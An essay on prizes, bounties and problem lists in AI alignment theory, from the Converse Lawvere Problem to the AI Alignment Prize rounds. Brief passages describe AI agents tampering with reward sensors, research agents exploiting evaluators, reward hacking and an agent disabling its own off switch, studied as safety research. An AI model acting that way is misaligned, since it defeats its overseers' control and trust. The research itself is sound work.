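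In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society was well placed to offer a prize because it wanted a machine that would bind corn into sheaves, did not mind how the machine worked, and could test one in an afternoon's harvesting. None of that year's entries worked well enough, so the judges kept the gold medal. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it the next year with an improved machine. But a clear need and a clear test are not enough if nobody knows enough to solve the problem, as was the case when a French fund offered 100,000 francs in the nineteenth century for a cure for cholera. Most of the money was still there well into the twentieth century.

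### A salary or a chance at a prize

The choice looks different to a researcher, who needs money to live on while working. Suppose a researcher has $20,000 in savings and can either take a job that pays $60,000 next year or spend the year unpaid on a prize problem, with a one in four chance of solving it.

On average income alone, the prize has to be at least $240,000, since a quarter of that is $60,000. But few people would swap a salary for a lottery ticket of the same average value. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's money is worth the same to them. The job turns $20,000 into $80,000, which is two doublings. A prize of $300,000 would turn it into $320,000, which is four, but a one in four chance of four doublings is worth only one. To match the job, the prize P has to offer eight:

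20,000 + P = 20,000 × 2⁸, so P = $5.1 million.

Now suppose a professor has the same savings and the same chance of success, but earns $60,000 from a university whatever they work on. If they try the problem and fail, they still have the $80,000 they would have had anyway. Even a $1,000 prize is a reason to try, if the problem is as interesting as the alternatives.

The exact figures are unreliable. With a one in ten chance of winning, the same assumption gives a prize of $21 billion. The example also leaves out the reputation that a winner gains, which would lower the prize needed, and rent, which would raise it. Still, anyone who is at all cautious about money will need a much larger prize to give up a salary than to do the same work while keeping one. This is a problem for sponsors who hope a prize will reach talented people unknown to grant committees, because many of those people can't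 afford to enter.

It would also be an expensive way to employ them. The sponsor would have a one-in-four chance of paying $5.1 million, or about $1.3 million on average, for a year's work that a $60,000 grant would have bought. But a grant can't guarantee a result, and somebody has to choose the right person in advance.

Real contests fit this picture reasonably well. The 26 teams competing for a $10 million private spaceflight prize spent over $100 million in total, so most of the money came from backers rather than the prize. Khan's winners were often rich, although it isn't clear how their wealth helped, and some winners of the AI Alignment Prize already had paid research posts. AI agents don't need a salary, but they too need a backer, because their computing can cost far more than a bounty pays, as it did for Epoch AI with Bloom's Erdős conjectures.

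### How much carries over to theory

Maurer and Scotchmer argue that one can compare ways of paying for research only within a particular creative environment. This is a good reason not to apply results about reaping machines directly to theorems. Some of Khan's objections also do not apply to mathematics. Nobody can patent a theorem, so a prize can't lose its best candidates to patents. The Royal Society of Arts had its clearest successes with things inventors could not patent, such as an improved lifeboat in 1802.

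A problem whose solution would be a theorem also suits a prize, because the sponsor can specify the result and recognise it. The effect of such a prize is less certain, since whoever proves a famous conjecture gets fame and job offers anyway, and the agricultural evidence suggests that these rewards matter more than cash. A prize is probably more likely to change what people do if the problem is obscure, because the prize then draws attention to it.

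A sponsor who offers a prize for a definition, such as the right formal model of an agent, can't specify the answer in advance, or the work would be nearly finished, and may not recognise it when it arrives. No practical trial can test it, so the judges have to rely on their taste, as they did at the industrial fairs, and entrants will reasonably try to guess what that taste is. Publishing the criteria in advance would help only if the sponsor knew the right criteria.

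The sponsor can instead reward the best recent work, and the findings of Jin and colleagues are somewhat encouraging for a narrow prize of this kind. But they studied prizes prominent enough for Wikipedia and topics with years of steady publication. A percentage taken from those topics is a poor predictor of a prize's effect in agent foundations, where the judges may know most of the entrants personally. All these studies also rely on counts of papers, citations, entries or patents, which can rise in a confused field without researchers understanding the subject any better.

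Unlike a prize, a grant doesn't require the sponsor to know what the answer will look like, only to judge that the researcher is able and is working on something important. The researcher also gets paid during the years when there is nothing to show. But a salary leaves no record of whether the work succeeded, which is a drawback for anyone who also wants to measure progress.

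## Problem lists in alignment theory

Alignment researchers have published problem lists since 2014, when only a handful of people worked on alignment theory full time. A few of the listed problems are stated as precisely as any in Garey and Johnson's table, but for most, nobody yet knows what an answer would look like.

### Questions from four lists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published one of the first lists. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote it in 2014 and later titled it "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". One of its problems is how a program should reason about actions it will not take. Suppose a program knows its own code and must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It looks for proofs about what follows from each choice. If it takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get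 nothing" is true in ordinary logic, where "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false. The program can find a proof of this sentence and take the $5 because of it. The proof is valid, so the open problem is to define another sense of "if" for the program to use. Decision theorists could test a proposed definition on examples, but they disagree about the right choice in many of them.

Soares and Fallenstein also asked how an agent could trust a successor more capable than itself. In the simplest formal version, the agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor would follow the same rule. The agent can't predict what the successor will do, so it tries to rely on the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. But by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove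 S. The agent therefore can't establish the principle for a successor with the same axioms. A logician could check whether a proposed agent design avoids this obstacle, so this version is close to a problem that a theorem could settle, but a proof wouldn't show whether the design is a good model of trust.

*Embedded Agency*, from the same institute, first appeared in 2018 and is about agents that are part of the world they act in. One question is how such an agent can model a world bigger than itself. Another is when a part of an agent has a goal of its own, which might conflict with the goals of the whole. The answers would be definitions, and for now only the researchers who find the questions confusing can judge them.

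Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, also from 2018, tries to turn such questions into ones that existing mathematics can handle. Learning theorists measure an agent by its regret:

regret = reward of the best policy for the real environment − reward the agent actually gets.

Learning theorists usually prove that an agent's regret per step shrinks towards zero as it learns. The standard proofs let the agent try everything, which is a bad idea if some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy looked for algorithms with provably low regret that can defer to a human adviser but rarely need to. Once the assumptions about the adviser are fixed, this problem can be solved by proving a theorem.

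The agenda also includes requests for definitions, such as how to measure how strongly a program pursues a given goal. Kosoy has proposed

−log₂ (chance that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well at the goal).

A program that only one random policy in 1,024 can match would score 10. Anyone can compute this for a small example, but it takes judgment to say whether the number captures what people mean by pursuing a goal. Kosoy's preferred test is whether a definition supports interesting theorems, which at least gives people outside the field something to check. (The AI Alignment Prize later rewarded both this agenda and *Embedded Agency*.)

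The UK government's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research grants. The institute wrote the project's problems for specialists in other fields, such as complexity theorists and economists. One problem concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. A dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. The problem is to design rules under which the honest debater can win without needing vastly more computing power. Another problem is to find out how human judges go wrong, which requires experiments rather than a proof or a definition.

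| List | Question | Form | Who could judge an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda (2014) | What would happen if a program did something it never does? | Request for a definition | Decision theorists, who disagree about the test cases |
| MIRI's agenda (2014) | Can an agent that acts on proofs trust a successor with the same axioms? | Nearly theorem-shaped | Logicians, for the formal part |
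| *Embedded Agency* (2018) | How can an agent model a world that contains it? | Request for a definition | Researchers in agent foundations |
| *Embedded Agency* (2018) | When does a part of an agent have its own goal? | Request for a definition | Researchers in agent foundations |
| Kosoy's agenda (2018) | Can an agent with an adviser avoid permanent mistakes and still learn well? | Theorem-shaped, given a model of the adviser | Learning theorists |
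| Kosoy's agenda (2018) | How strongly does a program pursue a goal? | Request for a definition | Anyone, partly, by the theorems it supports |
| Alignment Project (2025) | Can honest debaters win without vastly more computing power? | Theorem-shaped, given a model of the judge | Complexity theorists |
| Alignment Project (2025) | Where do human judges go wrong? | Experimental | Psychologists |

A carefully written problem can still include a request for a definition. Hilbert's tenth problem turned out to need a definition of an algorithm, which nobody could have supplied in 1900. The newest of the four lists has more questions that outsiders could answer, which may mean that the theory has matured. It may also mean that the funder included complexity theory questions because it wanted to hire complexity theorists. The debate problem has an exact form because it represents a human judge as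 a limited algorithm. If real judges are very different from that algorithm, a correct proof would show little about whether debate is safe.

### Agents as points in a space

An unusually exact problem came out of MIRI on 31 March 2017. Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, asked whether there is a topological space A with a continuous surjection

f : A → [0,1]ᴬ,

where [0,1]ᴬ is the space of continuous functions from A to the numbers between 0 and 1. A topological space is a set with a notion of which points are near one another. A function is continuous if small changes in its input make only small changes in its output, and a surjection onto a set is a function that reaches every member of it.

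Each point of A represents an agent. An agent meets one other agent, observes it completely, and then picks one of two actions, possibly at random. Its policy gives the probability that it takes the first action for each agent in A it could meet. The function f maps each agent to its policy, so f(a)(b) is the probability that agent a takes the first action when it meets agent b. Garrabrant wanted f to be continuous, so that similar agents have similar policies, and surjective, so that every continuous policy has an agent that follows it.

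Such a space would let agents reason about one another with no one outside the system. For example, for any agent c, there would be an agent that treats each agent the way that agent treats c. In October 2017 Garrabrant posed a stronger version, which would also guarantee a "FairBot", an agent that treats everyone exactly as they treat it.

One commenter objected to the continuity requirement. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player's best reply is to choose one side every time if the opponent plays heads slightly more than half the time, and the other side if the opponent plays heads slightly less than half the time. A continuous policy can't jump like this, so no agent in A could play the game perfectly. Garrabrant had already said that many details of the motivation could be different, and that he would welcome progress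 on similar questions.

He also said beforehand that a positive answer would be valuable for decision theory, while a negative one would mostly help people work out how close they could get to a positive answer.

### Lawvere's theorem

The problem is called the Converse Lawvere Problem, after a theorem that William Lawvere published in 1969. The theorem implies that if there is a continuous surjection from a space A onto the space of continuous functions from A to X, then every continuous function g from X to X has a fixed point, meaning a point x with g(x) = x.

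To prove this, define

h(a) = g(f(a)(a)).

In terms of agents, h is the policy of looking at how an agent a treats itself, applying g to that, and treating a accordingly. This policy is continuous, so some agent b follows it, and f(b) = h. Now let b meet itself:

h(b) = g(f(b)(b)) = g(h(b)).

The first equality is the definition of h, and the second holds because f(b) is h. So h(b) is a fixed point of g.

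This short argument is behind many famous results, including Cantor's theorem that no set can be matched one-to-one with the set of all its subsets, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the existence of uncomputable problems. In Cantor's case, a subset of A amounts to a function from A to {yes, no}. The function that swaps yes and no has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem no function from A can reach every subset. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) shows that for plain sets, where functions need not be continuous, f can exist only if X has a single element, so the problem is interesting only because Garrabrant required continuity.

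With X = [0,1], the usual argument against f fails because every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which holds for a solid ball in any number of dimensions. Garrabrant noticed that the fixed-point theorems decision theorists use come in two families. Lawvere's theorem covers results about self-reference, including the ones that let programs cooperate after reading each other's code, while Brouwer's covers the existence of equilibria in games. A suitable choice of A would make the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem a special case of Lawvere's and so join the two families. According to Garrabrant, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan had pointed out the connection and asked the same question three years before.

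The lack of an obvious obstacle doesn't mean that A exists. In *Cantor's theorem for posets*, Trimble studied a similar question about ordered sets, where the functions must preserve order. Let X consist of 0 and 1, with 0 below 1. Every order-preserving function from X to itself has a fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem doesn't rule out a surjection, but Trimble proved by another argument that none exists.

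### What people could rule out

Garrabrant's post already excluded two variants. If a circle replaces [0,1], no A exists, because rotating the circle moves every point. Garrabrant had also first asked for an f that is not only surjective but one-to-one, with a continuous inverse. Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, showed that this is impossible. With such an f, the proof of Lawvere's theorem would produce a fixed point of g that varies continuously with g. But this fails for the functions that add a number t to x and cut the result off at 0 and 1. Their only fixed point is 0 when t is negative and 1 when t is positive, so it has to jump as t passes through zero.

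David Simmons, replying to the post, ruled out a large class of spaces that includes the line, the plane and their higher-dimensional versions. The idea behind the proof is that f can respond only so finely to its inputs, and there is always some policy that responds more finely. Simmons also gave a finite example of how expensive rich policies are. Suppose strings of bits describe the agents, and consider the policies that read the first n bits of the other agent's description and answer 0 or 1. There are

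2^(2ⁿ)

of them, so an agent's description needs 2ⁿ bits just to specify which policy it follows. If the policies read 30 bits, the descriptions need more than a billion. An agent then has to be far more detailed than anything its fellow agents can take in.

Another commenter hoped that the number line with the whole numbers removed might serve as A, but found a mistake in the argument and proved that several more kinds of space fail.

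### An answer in spirit

By November 2017, Eisenstat had a different kind of answer, which relies on reflective oracles. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced them. Like the oracles behind the relativization barrier, a reflective oracle is imaginary, but it answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Given a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a threshold p, the oracle reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

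The oracle's randomness avoids a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make the program always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle answers all such questions correctly at once.

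Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, took the agents to be programs with access to such an oracle and numbered them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each program receives the number of the agent it meets. One difficulty is that some programs run for ever on some inputs and so have no policy. Eisenstat solved it with a procedure for playing the part of program i when it meets n:

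1. Ask the oracle whether program i outputs 1 on input n with probability greater than ½.
2. After a yes, toss a coin, and on heads stop and output 1. After a no, toss a coin, and on heads stop and output 0.
3. On tails, ask again with a threshold in the middle of the range that is left (¾ after a yes, ¼ after a no), and continue in the same way.

Each round has an even chance of being the last, so the procedure is certain to stop. If program i always halts, the procedure outputs 1 with the same probability as the program. If it doesn't, the oracle's answers still determine a probability, and the procedure outputs 1 with that probability. This gives a single function f(i, n) that is computable with the oracle, and every policy computable with the oracle is f(i, ·) for some i. This would be impossible without an oracle, because f(n, n) + 1 would then be computable but would differ from f(i,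 ·) for every i.

Eisenstat wrote that this answered the problem "in spirit" and left the topological question open, but found the answer equally satisfying for studying agents that reason about one another. The same method handles an analogue of the stronger version with FairBot. The method doesn't really unite the two families of theorems, though. Eisenstat derived Brouwer's theorem from the construction but admitted that the derivation is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses a generalization of Brouwer's theorem.

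### McCallum's two answers

The mathematician Rupert McCallum first announced that the answer to the original question was yes. He submitted a paper to the journal *Geometry and Topology*, then realized that his construction used two different topologies on A. His May 2020 preprint, *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, answers no to the question as Garrabrant posed it and yes to a version with two topologies.

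The argument for "no" takes up one paragraph and draws on reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs. Lawvere's proof is constructive, meaning that it gives a method for finding the fixed point, whereas Brouwer's theorem is not constructive and can't be proved in a weak axiom system that permits only computable constructions. McCallum concludes that f would have to contain all the missing information, and argues that it can't. But McCallum doesn't carry out the decisive step, writing only that "there should be no difficulty". The argument also doesn't identify any step that depends on A having only one topology, although McCallum believes that a suitable f exists when there are two. The answer may well be no, but this argument is weak support for it, and it would be safer to treat the original question as open.

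In the version with two topologies, an agent is a string of 0s and 1s with more bits than there are whole numbers. The policy that f assigns to an agent can depend on infinitely many of these bits, as many as there are whole numbers. But when one agent responds to another, its response can depend on only finitely many of the other's bits for any given degree of precision. This fits Simmons's observation that agents need to be more detailed than what other agents can see of them.

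A continuous surjection exists here for a rather trivial reason. There are exactly as many continuous policies as infinite sequences of bits, so f can treat the beginning of an agent's string as the name of a policy and look that policy up in a table.

McCallum made the stronger claim that f can be chosen so that Lawvere's proof yields Brouwer's theorem. This requires the policy h in the proof to be one that agents can follow, so h too must depend on only finitely many bits for any given precision. In a second edition dated October 2026, Higuchi stresses that this extra condition doesn't follow from the existence of the surjection. Higuchi does not reproduce McCallum's proofs.

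No f can meet the condition for this space when X = [0,1]. Let d(a) = f(a)(a) be the way agent a treats itself. If g is the identity, then h is d, so d would have to be a permitted policy. Finitely many bits of a would then suffice to estimate d(a) to within 0.1. Let p be the policy that answers 1 if this estimate is below ½ and 0 otherwise. It also uses finitely many bits, so it is a permitted policy. When p answers 1, d(a) is below 0.6, and when p answers 0, d(a) is above 0.4, so p(a) never equals d(a). But f is a surjection, so some agent b follows p, and then p(b) = f(b)(b) = d(b), a contradiction.

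Only the lookup table remains of the "yes", and it has no bearing on Brouwer's theorem. McCallum did get one correction at the time, on a side issue. In the comments on his forum summary, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, Alex Mennen showed that a claim about policies with limited computing time was empty, and McCallum accepted this.

Garrabrant's problem had a fixed, exact statement, so topologists could in principle have judged any answer to it, including McCallum's. But the exact statement gave nobody a reason to check his answer.

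### Brouwer from Lawvere in another universe

Bauer and Hanson (2024) eventually derived Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's, in a project about the real numbers rather than agents. *The Countable Reals* constructs a topos, a kind of alternative mathematical universe, in which A can be the set of whole numbers.

In ordinary mathematics the whole numbers can't play this role. Given any f, let p(n) be 1 if f(n)(n) is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Then p differs from every f(n), so f isn't a surjection. This definition needs the law of excluded middle, by which f(n)(n) either is below ½ or isn't. Bauer and Hanson's universe lacks that law and the axiom of countable choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary choices. Their f comes from a sequence of numbers that Joseph Miller constructed. The sequence already contains any number between 0 and 1 that a program can compute from it, provided the result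 doesn't depend on how the sequence is written down. In this universe Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in a few lines, in any finite number of dimensions and in infinitely many.

Eisenstat had guessed in 2017 that a universe of roughly this type would be the right setting for the reflective-oracle construction, and left the idea for future work. Bauer and Hanson's result also implies that any proof that the answer to Garrabrant's question is no has to use excluded middle or some form of choice, because without them the answer can be yes.

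### Did the answer matter to decision theory?

There is little sign that McCallum's preprint changed how anybody thinks about agents. He noted that his space is probably too large for practical use and suggested that MIRI look for smaller ones.

Researchers who need agents that can model one another have used reflective oracles instead. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies them to an old problem in game theory, which is how to ensure that players who learn about one another each start by giving some probability to what the others will actually do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses them in a theory of how multiple agents learn together. Reflective oracles can't run on a computer, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that some of them are limit computable, which means that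 a program can approximate their answers better and better, but there is no way to tell how close the approximation is.

The most useful answer to the problem came from reflective oracles, which date from 2015, two years before the question was posed. The question was still worth asking, because it led Eisenstat to show how much reflective oracles could do. Garrabrant noted in October 2017 that they might already offer most of the benefits he wanted from A. The topological problem stood in for a less exact goal, which was to find a good model of agents that can observe one another. Eisenstat achieved that goal to a fair extent without solving the stated problem. Someone who measured progress only by the stated problem would have recorded none in 2017 and a solution in 2020, although the 2017 work mattered much more to the field.

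### The natural latents bounty

In April 2025 the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture about natural latents, their proposed account of why different minds should arrive at the same concepts. Suppose somebody tosses a bent coin 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the first thousand results, X₂ the second thousand, and Λ the coin's bias. Once you know Λ, the first half of the tosses tells you nothing more about the second. Either half alone is also enough to estimate Λ well, and seeing the other half would improve the estimate only slightly. Two people who each saw one half would therefore form much the same idea of the coin. In terms of mutual information, written I, the conditions are

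I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε,  I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε,  I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small allowance for error. Wentworth and Lorell call such a Λ a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic one satisfies a stricter version of the last two conditions, in which each half of the data fixes Λ almost exactly. The precise bias of a coin doesn't qualify, because a thousand tosses can't pin it down to many decimal places, but a rounded value might. The conjecture is that whenever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one with errors of comparable size. If so, the theory needs only the simpler kind.

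Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in August 2025. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a companion result about redrawing Λ at random using only one half of the data was wrong. At the end of that month, Lorell published a corrected version that measures the errors differently.

The sponsors of this bounty were also its judges and its most active contestants. That worked fairly well because the statement was exact enough for outsiders to find a mistake. But changing the measure of error changes the theorem, and only Wentworth and Lorell can say whether the new one serves their purpose. The $500 can't have paid for much of anyone's time, so it probably served mainly to advertise the question. AI systems proved hundreds of much harder statements in autumn 2026, so a conjecture this short will probably be settled soon if somebody uses enough computing power. A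 proof can't establish whether natural latents describe the concepts that people and AI systems really share.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

In February 2025 Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published a conjecture in complexity theory. ARC, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had earlier run a contest on a much less exact question, how to elicit latent knowledge. The conjecture grew out of Timothy Gowers's principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks in a form that a computer can check and use, which is possible only if surprising behaviour has explanations of reasonable length.

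The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into other strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. Say that a circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. One would therefore expect about

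2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ

exceptions, and the chance of there being none is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10 that is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit has property P, something about its structure is almost certainly responsible.

The conjecture is that there is a fast program V that takes as input a circuit C and a string π, which serves as an explanation and is not much longer than C. If C has property P, some π makes V accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no π does.

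ARC asks only that V should seldom be wrong about a random circuit. If V had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would imply that NP = coNP, which means that whenever short evidence can confirm every "yes" answer to a problem, short evidence can also confirm every "no". Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, but the conjecture as stated could be true even if the two differ.

The conjecture would be very hard to refute, because a refutation would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, a fast program could determine whether a circuit has property P without being given an explanation, and the conjecture would be true. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026, so no person or AI system had refuted the conjecture by then. Complexity theorists could still argue against it by showing that some widely believed assumption, such as the security of a form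 of encryption, implies that it is false.

A proof is the more accessible outcome, and complexity theorists or Lean could check one. It might still disappoint ARC, because the statement doesn't require π to be an explanation that a person would recognise, so V could exploit some peculiarity of circuits that has no counterpart in neural networks. In October 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson tried to bring the conjecture closer to its purpose by proposing to replace random circuits with very wide neural networks with random weights. They showed that the outputs of such networks are nearly independent if each neuron's activation function averages to zero, as a standard one does when suitably shifted. This gives a baseline for what counts as a coincidence in a neural network, though trained networks are very different from random ones.

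## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019

On 3 November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev announced the AI Alignment Prize, which offered $5,000 for publicly posted work "advancing understanding of AI alignment" without setting a particular problem. Both were regular contributors to LessWrong, a forum where much of alignment theory first appears. Paul Christiano funded the prize, and no organisation was behind it.

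*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) asked for novel ideas that the entrant had first published online before the end of the year. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. They had to concern future AI systems more intelligent than humans, not the dangers of existing machine learning systems. The organizers would judge entries "subjectively", and Christiano would have the final say. One to five winners would share the money, with at least half going to first place.

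Below the announcement, a reader whose job was alignment research asked whether to leave the prize to others, and the organizers replied that they did not want to exclude experts. They also said that a paper arguing that alignment is less of a problem than people think could qualify. Another reader found it unclear what kind of writing the organizers wanted, and expected amateurs to ask what chance they had against professionals. A third pointed out that the prize gave people a reason to hold back their ideas until just before the deadline, because later entries could borrow from earlier ones. The field would gain more from seeing the ideas at once. The organizers offered feedback on early entries, which was a small reason to post sooner.

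Like a recognition prize, the AI Alignment Prize could reward work on questions nobody had thought to list, but its results could show only which recent work the judges liked best.

### Four rounds

| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Prizes | Promised minimum | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
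| 3 | April to June 2018 | From 12 people | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, the forum's summary page, puts the total at $50,000, although the four amounts it lists add up to $60,000.

The number of entries was a poor measure of the field. Entries fell by three-quarters in a year, but the two smallest rounds included Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, Alexander Turner's work on side effects and *Embedded Agency*. The judges evidently thought well of the last round, since they paid twice the promised minimum even though it had the fewest entries.

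A person could win only once per round but could win in several rounds. Scott Garrabrant and Kosoy each had a part in three of the 17 prizes, and Turner won two. Those eight prizes totaled $38,000, nearly two-thirds of the money, including Abram Demski's share of the prize for *Embedded Agency*. These three may have done the best work, or the judges may have preferred a certain kind of work. It is hard to tell without a more objective standard.

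### What the judges praised

Garrabrant won the first round with the post "Goodhart Taxonomy", which divides Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Suppose a basketball coach can't observe ability directly and chooses players by some measure of it.

The first mechanism, regressional Goodhart, occurs whenever the measure is imperfect. If the measure U is the sum of ability V and unrelated noise X,

U = V + X,

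then the players with the highest U tend to have high X as well as high V. If V and X are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, a player who is 20 points above average on U is on average only 10 points above average in ability. The coach should still pick the players with the highest scores, but should expect to be disappointed.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the measure goes outside its usual range. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, for example by taking up basketball in the hope of growing taller. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people know the measure and exploit it, for example by lying about their height.

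Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called the post an excellent write-up. They noted that Goodhart's law was already widely known, but gave the post first prize because this new way of breaking the law down seemed very valuable. The other five winners received $2,000 each. They included Kosoy, for proving performance bounds for agents that learn goals from one another, and John Maxwell. The judges weren't fans of Maxwell's overall proposal, which could therefore hardly have won a prize for solving a stated problem, but they found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing.

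In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave $5,000 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on agents that learn to maximise a reward signal. The paper classifies the ways such an agent could end up pursuing something its designers did not want, for instance by tampering with its sensors. The judges praised its detail, its rigour and how it brought together a lot of earlier work.

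After the award, a reader posted a list of technical objections to the paper. The paper suggests giving the agent information about the value of situations other than the one it is in, so that it can't corrupt all the information by tampering with its surroundings. The reader objected that an agent could learn everything about people's preferences in familiar situations and still be wrong about new ones that nobody had described to it. Everitt thanked the reader and promised to update the draft. A survey of possible failures can still be useful despite such an objection, though an equally serious objection to a proof might have cost its author the prize.

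Kosoy won again in the second round, with a mathematical treatment of quantilization, which is a remedy for extremal Goodhart. Instead of taking the action with the highest score, the agent starts from a policy that people consider reasonably safe, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of what that policy might do. If the safe policy causes a disaster with probability p, the agent does so with probability at most

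p / q.

If p is one in a million and the agent picks from the best 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000. Alex Zhu received the smallest prize of the round for posts that had "good framings" of several problems and led to a surprising amount of good discussion.

The third round had two winners. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave Kosoy $7,500 for her agenda because it was much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic, suggested future research, and explained her choice of problems concretely enough for people to disagree productively. Turner received $2,500 for two posts on how to stop an agent from causing harmful side effects, and the judges were especially happy with the discussion the posts generated.

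One of Turner's posts came closer to solving a stated problem than the judges' comment suggests. His first post had proposed whitelisting, which allows an agent to cause only the kinds of change on an approved list. Demski objected that such an agent might be "clingy", meaning that it would treat every unlisted change as its own fault and so try to stop other people from changing things. Turner expected to spend a summer on this objection, but he found an answer after about five hours of thought and spent another eight formalizing it and writing it up.

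*Announcement*, by Mowshowitz and Slepnev, listed the fourth round's winners in January 2019 without reasons for the choices. Turner received $7,500 for attainable utility preservation, a better way of limiting side effects, and Demski and Garrabrant received the same amount for *Embedded Agency*. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai won $2,500 each.

The organizers gave reasons for 13 of the 17 prizes. By a rough count, in half of these cases they mainly praised a clear write-up, a useful framing or the discussion that the work had produced or might produce. In others they praised rigour, steady progress or a new approach. They did not credit any winner with solving a problem that somebody else had posed. This is unsurprising, because researchers were still looking for the field's definitions. The list of winners is therefore a better guide to what people found illuminating in 2018 than to what they had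 established.

Slepnev also sent feedback to many entrants, mostly making the same point. He compared alignment research to building a bridge from one bank of a river, with materials that people understand, such as mathematics and computer science. He thought too many entrants were trying to build with things on the far bank, such as empathy or desire, without knowing how those work. The judges could use this standard to rule out weak entries, but they had no similar standard for ranking the good ones.

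### What became of the winning works

Garrabrant's taxonomy is the easiest to follow. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), David Manheim helped turn the post into a paper with more detail on each mechanism. Manheim entered the paper in the second round, along with his own post about what it meant for AI, but won nothing. He had kept the discussion of AI out of the paper partly to reach a wider readership and partly because agreement on those points had proved difficult.

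*Embedded Agency*, also a prizewinner, uses the four mechanisms to explain how an agent can fail when its stated goal differs slightly from the intended one. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four before presenting its own case studies.

Researchers still cite the paper in 2026, though not always for the taxonomy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits it with separating harmless drift in a measure from optimization that targets the gap between the measure and the goal. That distinction matters for AI agents that do research, because some of their errors are accidental and others come from exploiting the evaluator. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites it only for the popular version of Goodhart's law, which is much older than the taxonomy. Anyone measuring the taxonomy's influence by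 counting citations would include both papers.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes two of the four categories. It objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about and would make any natural definition that included it very broad. The second objection is a good one, because Goodhart was describing regularities that collapse under pressure. In the regressional case the measure keeps its usual relation to the goal, and the only mistake is to take high scores at face value. No proof could settle whether to call this Goodhart's law. The best evidence for the taxonomy is that people have kept finding it useful, which the judges could only guess would happen in 2018.

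Turner's attainable utility preservation developed into a more conventional line of research. Besides its main task, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals. For each action it compares how well it could achieve each of these goals after the action with how well it could after doing nothing, and it pays a penalty for the differences:

penalty(a) = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(a) − Q₂(nothing)| + ⋯

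where Qᵢ(a) is how well it could achieve goal i after action a. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer achieve goals that need the vase. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and the penalty counts this too, because it ignores the sign of the difference.

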